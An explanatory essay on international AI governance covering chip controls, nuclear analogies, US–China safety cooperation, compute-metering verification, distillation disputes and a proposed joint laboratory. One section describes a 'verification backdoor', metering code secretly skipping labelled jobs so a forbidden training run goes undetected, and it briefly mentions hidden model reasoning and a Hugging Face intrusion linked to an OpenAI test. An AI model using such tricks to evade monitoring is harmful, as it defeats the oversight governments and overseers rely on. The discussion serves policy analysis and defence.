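Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium because each needs an input that is hard to make and that governments might control. It also argues that outsiders can detect large data centres, citing an Amazon campus designed to draw 960 megawatts from a nuclear power station.

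*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts much of this comparison. Chips are expensive, countable and made by very few companies. But border guards can detect uranium and plutonium by their radiation, whereas a smuggled chip gives off no signal. Some chips also run in private buildings rather than at large cloud companies, which might report on their customers.

AI Frontiers (2025) cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as evidence that export controls are being evaded. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, but Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. If slightly weaker open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have less need for the best chips.

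These points weaken the case for using chips to control AI in general. They matter less for limiting the largest training runs, since a few thousand smuggled chips would not be enough for one. Companies can also reuse their chips to train new models, whereas a power reactor uses up its fuel, so inspectors would have to keep checking how companies used their chips as well as how many they had bought.

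### Which nuclear lessons survive

Not everyone who defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons claims that the two are alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that many of their uses of that history don't depend on a close similarity between the technologies. For example, a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software is a useful warning. FIIA (2024), a Finnish research institute, draws on the nuclear arms race to warn that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the more critical view that traditional arms control is a poor fit for very advanced AI.

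Hatz's review includes cautionary lessons from the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. From this, the philosopher Toby Ord infers that an AI developer should not leave safety work until just before it builds very powerful AI, because rivals who have stolen its ideas will be close behind. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China is likely to see an AI agreement the same way if it freezes an American lead.

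Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI presents verification problems like those of the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspection agency, and laboratories can use much of the same equipment to work on vaccines and weapons. The treaty is a discouraging precedent for any AI agreement that depends on separating peaceful from hostile research.

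Test-ban monitors avoided this problem by measuring only an explosion's yield. The AI Frontiers slowdown proposal would instead place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to code, staff messages and records of computing use. The inspectors could allow training that improved a safety score without greatly increasing capability, so the agreement would itself rely on separating safety from capability. The proposal argues that the loss of secrecy would be small because AI companies already leak badly.

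That argument weakens the objection to inspection but doesn't remove it. A spy steals some secrets, while these inspectors could read nearly everything, including any work the company did for its country's armed forces. The proposal's precedent is the Russian and American inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but their job was much narrower. Both governments might accept inspections this broad if they came to fear the technology more than each other, but until then an agreement that needs them will be difficult to reach.

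Rivals can also limit what they do with a technology instead of what they own. Klyman and Piliero's example is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and left each navy free to build ships. Vaynman and Volpe recommend the same approach for technologies in the dead zone, though they warn that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Rules of conduct also work only on people who can choose to obey them, so they would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not order or notice at the time.

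## What AI rivals could share and have shared

Arms control may not suit AI as a whole, but rivals could still work together on parts of AI safety research. In April 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues published *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which compares four such parts by how much a state would risk by working on them with a rival. Their analysis can be checked against what governments and companies have shared.

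### Four risks in four areas

Joint safety research could advance AI capability everywhere, as RLHF did. It could also help one partner more than the other. If a project advances both countries' AI by three months, the gap between them stays the same, but if it advances the leader's by one month and the follower's by four, the gap shrinks by three months.

Some projects would expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers need to know how a power grid works to estimate how badly AI-assisted hackers could damage it. A partner could also use a project for sabotage, for instance by putting a backdoor (a hidden way in) into shared software.

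Bucknall and colleagues apply these four risks to four areas. Verification mechanisms are ways of checking claims about AI systems, chips or data centres. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and research software, and evaluation means methods of measuring what models can do and how safe they are. Their assessments are roughly these:

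| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms a known claim | Unlikely if both sides agree what a check will reveal | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems | A backdoor could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely if the text stays general | Not directly, but a partner may push standards that favour its own companies |
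| Infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools serve capability research | Possible, though partners could notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Likely to be a problem, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluation | Only indirectly, if developers chase the scores | Possible if partners share elicitation methods | Likely for cyber tests, unlikely for tests of bias | Possible if partners get access to models |

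Verification and protocols are easier to share because they add little new knowledge about AI. If inspectors confirm that a company trained a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, they learn nothing about how good the model is. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

The purpose of evaluation, by contrast, is to find out something new, and its methods can be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. This instruction is as useful to a developer as it is to a tester who wants to see a model at its best.

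The risk of sharing varies at least as much within each area as between areas. Among evaluations, a test for biased answers is much safer to share than a test for hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, whereas a partner with access to a shared computing cluster could train a dangerous model on it. Talks about protocols can also become sensitive if they move from general standards for protecting model weights to the details of each side's defences.

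Bucknall and colleagues did not compare benefits and do not recommend avoiding the two riskier areas. A protocol can be safe to share because it contains very little. A joint cyber evaluation would be much riskier, but both governments might learn of a danger that neither had recognised.

### Checking a rival's use of computing power

Suppose two governments want to limit the largest training runs and pay a joint team to build a meter that counts the calculations in each run. This project is a good test of the ranking because it falls in one of the two easier areas and an agreement might depend on the meter.

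The meter would do little for capability. At most, a very precise one might help engineers notice idle chips. If they then raised the chips' average output from 40% to 45% of the maximum, the same hardware would do 12.5% more calculations. But frontier developers already measure chip output closely.

Protecting secrets is a bigger problem. Engineers who build a meter into a chip need to know how the chip works, and the United States would not want to show China the design of its best chips. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for equipment that doesn't depend on the chip's design. That would keep the design secret, but inspectors who visited a data centre to check the equipment could still see the centre's layout and security systems.

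The hardest risk to manage is a "verification backdoor". For example, one country's engineers could write the part of the metering program that adds up the calculations and secretly make it skip any job with a certain label. Their government could then train a forbidden model while the meter showed nothing unusual. This would be worse than having no meter, because the other government would trust the reading and might stop looking for evidence elsewhere.

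Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. If 20 reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of spotting the backdoor, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That chance would be lower if the reviewers all used the same tools and overlooked the same things.

Encryption standards offer some experience of sharing security work openly. The Advanced Encryption Standard came from an open competition that the US government ran between 1997 and 2000. Cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs, and a Belgian design won. Governments and banks around the world still rely on it. But in the 2000s American and international standards bodies also approved a method of generating random numbers called Dual EC. Because the method was public, two researchers at Microsoft were able to point out in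 2007 that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. Their warning did not have its full effect until 2013, when the US standards agency advised against using Dual EC after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness.

Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the machine in the data centre is running it, or that nobody has altered the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues therefore want tamper-resistant meters, backed by other checks such as inspecting some chip shipments. A government that hid a training run from the meter would then also have to hide the chips.

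The ranking holds up fairly well for joint research on a meter, especially if the team publishes its work, but less well for installing one, because each side would have to let equipment it didn't build alone into its most valuable data centres. But each side would be both inspector and inspected, as in the nuclear test measurements of 1988, so each would want a meter that was accurate and revealed little else.

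### What governments have shared

Scientists share far more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American safety research still has no foreign co-author.

This kind of openness can also advance capability. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The design let researchers train much deeper networks, and developers in both countries still build on it.

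Official cooperation began later. AI first appeared on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, and the two governments held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to reveal anything about its command systems, which made the agreement easier to reach but means neither can check that the other is keeping it.

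The international AI safety reports involve somewhat more exchange. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, and fuller editions followed in 2025 and 2026. Contributors review existing evidence, so a government reveals little by taking part. It can still benefit, because officials who disagree about whether a danger exists will struggle to agree on a response. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments might press for conclusions that suit them.

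Chinese and American companies have made similar safety promises. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate national pledge that year. Bucknall and colleagues call this "coordination," meaning that each party pursues a shared goal on its own. They reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as the tests that American and British government institutes ran together.

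### The contacts of 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might misuse it, which made that danger easier to take seriously. Criminals with a strong hacking model threaten both countries, so the two governments can agree on action against them more easily than on limits on themselves.

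At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for serious AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In May, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had suggested discussing chips in separate meetings, which he thought might improve the atmosphere.

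Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at their Washington summit later that week. The two sides also set up a formal dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

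A useful alert need not contain much about the model. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face in July, the affected country would want to know when the intrusion began, how to recognise it and how to stop it. Countries must exchange similar information after a nuclear accident. The sender would still reveal that its safeguards had failed, and perhaps that its model could do something new.

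Delay may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own test, and no one can send a warning before knowing that one is needed. The companies running the models would usually know first, but The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the plan's weaknesses. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

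Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and made the promise, described earlier, about military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for joint work against AI's security risks. Washington had tightened its technology controls days earlier, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate. Yet NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. The two governments were evidently still able to make promises, but neither has yet had to hand over technical knowledge during a dispute like this.

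The planned exchange of testing methods would come closest to that. The two governments could compare general advice, but they seem less likely to share detailed methods. In August the White House discussed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry keeping it private could give favoured companies a head start. If the White House won't show the framework to smaller American companies, it is unlikely to show it to China.

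This record fits half of the ranking by Bucknall and colleagues. As their analysis would predict, governments have mostly chosen protocols and have avoided joint testing of advanced models. But none of their agreements so far provides for joint research on verification, which should also be relatively easy, probably because governments have little to verify. A government does not urgently need a compute meter until it seriously considers limiting computing power, and the research may then come too late to help the negotiators.

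### Sharing between companies

Companies in the same country can share more. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to cooperate on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about certain weaknesses, threats and worrying new abilities in their models. Each has a selfish reason to take part, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Most of what they exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much it helps.

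OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well.

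This was evaluation, one of the two harder areas, but the companies chose an easy version of it. They tested models already on sale through the ordinary developer interface, though with some safeguards relaxed. Neither company handed over model weights, and each could keep its most sensitive tests private. Both operated under American law, so either could have sued if the other had broken their agreement.

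The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies but requires less sharing. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, who accepted it as voluntary but "morally binding". According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
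2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to have its internal team and external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

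Under the accord, each company watches its own models, and the only joint commitment is a promise to meet regularly and work out common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. One company's auditor could therefore test much less thoroughly than another's, and the public might not be able to tell.

If several companies hired the same auditor, it could compare them fairly and warn all of them about a problem it had found in one. The auditor would also know several competitors' secrets, but the companies could limit the risk of leaks with contracts, as banks and their accountants do.

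A government can play the same role. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre can test all three companies' models without any company seeing another's. The United States and China have no institution above them that both would trust to do this, which is a major reason arrangements between American companies are hard to extend to Chinese ones.

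### When access itself transfers capability

Even companies under the same government limit each other's access to their models. In August 2025, the same month Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Both kinds of access let a competitor send questions and keep the answers, though their purposes differ.

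Distillation makes a model more capable by training it on such answers. The model, called the student, learns to answer like a stronger model, called the teacher. If the student assigns probability *p* to the teacher's answer, its error on that question is −ln(*p*). The error is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and about 0.7 when it is 50%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error.

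This can take surprisingly few answers. The American developers of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model in the safety tax study discussed earlier, trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. That training accounts for the large gain in mathematics and science described there, although the Alibaba model probably already had much of the ability and the training only drew it out. Still, a follower that copies selected skills in this way can save a good deal of research, though it will find it hard to overtake the leader by copying alone.

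R1's developers had openly released it, so nobody objected. The current dispute is about models whose owners restrict distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The Straits Times reports that the six include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that China called the accusation "groundless". Outsiders can't easily tell how much these companies gained, because they also do strong research of their own.

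Distillation complicates safety cooperation because a thorough test of a model may produce the data a distiller wants. A Chinese institute that tested an American model on 10,000 hard programming tasks would get up to 10,000 worked answers. The American company could run the tests itself and send back only the scores, but then the institute would have to trust the company. The company could also limit the number of questions or offer only older models. Those limits would reduce the risk of distillation but make the test less informative.

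Protection against distillation can obstruct safety work in other ways. Since its first reasoning model in 2024, OpenAI has hidden the full text of its models' reasoning from users, partly to keep its competitive advantage. Rivals would find that text very useful for training their own models. Outside safety researchers also want to read it, because it may show that a model is planning something it doesn't mention in its answer.

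Distillation strengthens the case for sharing some safety methods. If a Chinese developer has already copied an ability without its safeguards, the United States can't protect its lead by withholding a publishable method for training refusals. Sharing the method would add little to the developer's capability and might make the copy less dangerous. But the distillation accusations make sharing politically awkward. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the two governments might take up distillation at later meetings, once they trust each other more.

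### The case against cooperation

The simplest argument against cooperation is that the leading country has more to lose. Trump takes roughly this view when he resists new guardrails for fear of weakening American leadership. If the United States has better safety researchers as well as better models, China will gain more from an equal exchange than America will.

But a leader can benefit from a gift. Suppose a rival's AI has a probability *p* each year of causing an accident that would cost the leader an amount *D*, and a shared method would prevent a fraction *f* of such accidents. If sharing costs the leader an advantage worth *L* a year, it pays to share when

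*f* × *p* × *D* > *L*

If *p* is 2%, *D* is $1 trillion and *f* is a quarter, the left side is $5 billion. Sharing a method that gave the rival a large capability gain could easily cost more than that, while sharing one that its researchers had already read about would cost almost nothing. These figures are invented, and real governments would disagree about all of them. The rival might also use its AI more boldly once the AI seemed safer, as some feared Pakistan would do with locked nuclear weapons, and then *p* would fall by less than expected.

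David Sacks objects that Washington could not check whether China kept its commitments. This is a strong argument against relying on a promise of restraint, but it doesn't apply to a warning or a software patch, which helps the recipient even if the recipient is dishonest. The sender only has to make sure the information isn't more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

Some critics also fear that China would use talks to learn about American AI. The former officials whom Chow interviewed reply that Washington learns about China in the same way. Both arguments can be right. The exchange can't improve both countries' relative positions, but it may stop each from overestimating the other and taking greater risks to keep up. That benefit depends on officials getting accurate information, but each side has reasons to present itself favorably.

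Chinese critics make the opposite complaint, that safety rules would stop their country from catching up. Sharing methods addresses this complaint better than limiting development does, because it doesn't keep any country from advancing. This difference may also explain why Beijing has accepted a dialogue and an alert channel while objecting to measures that could hold its companies back.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

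One proposal is to share both safety and capability work, so that the two need not be separated. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the U.S. and Chinese governments should jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. They think a race is dangerous because the loser could face a rival with overwhelming military power. A country that saw itself falling behind might attack before its rival gained that power.

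Disarmament worked for nuclear weapons partly because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something else. Goldstein and Salib think nobody will give up advanced AI in the same way, because the systems with military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth. But software is easier to share than missiles. The leader can copy a model for the other side at almost no cost, and the other side then catches up immediately.

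A simple promise to share every new model would not be credible, since either country could secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib propose making the shared laboratory so good that no secret project could beat it. It would merge a leading company from each country (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek), and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and each would get roughly half of the computing power for running the models. Without a race, the laboratory could also spend more time on safety.

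If rivals can't share important safety work without also sharing capability, the plan to share everything would at least remove the need to separate the two. It would also end the partners' dispute over distillation, because neither would need to copy what it already owned.

Secret projects would still be a problem. A country could take the joint model, which it would receive anyway, and improve it in private with a much smaller team than it would need to beat the laboratory from scratch. To rule this out, each government would need to know how the other was using its chips, so the laboratory would depend on the same verification tools as a limit on training. Goldstein and Salib could reply that a small private lead matters less when both countries start from an excellent model. That is plausible unless a small lead can grow quickly, for example because AI speeds up AI research.

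International projects don't always stay at the frontier either. The International Space Station shows that the United States and Russia can run a complicated project together for decades. But ITER, a fusion experiment that includes both countries and China, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies are on course to overtake it. If the joint laboratory fell behind too, each country would have a strong reason to return to its own companies.

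The laboratory might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. It would combine the best researchers of both countries with the world's largest supply of chips, and Goldstein and Salib count the faster exchange of ideas as an advantage. Whether the world would be safer depends on how much of the saved time the laboratory spent on safety, and two governments expecting great wealth from its models might be impatient.

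An equal division of computing power would go against current American policy. Washington would have to give China access to the chips it is now trying to withhold, and American companies would have to give up a lead they have spent heavily to build. A serious accident or a clear loss of that lead could change American minds, but the 1946 plan for an international atomic authority failed under somewhat similar conditions, when one country was ahead and the other suspected a trap.

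Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more modest version, a shared computing cluster for safety research. Both countries could use it to test methods of proving what its chips were doing, and so gain experience with verification before an agreement depended on it. Bucknall and colleagues class infrastructure among the harder areas for cooperation because a partner could misuse the computers, but the partners could keep the cluster too small to train a frontier model. Researchers could still do a great deal with it, since very little of the published safety research described earlier needed a frontier model.
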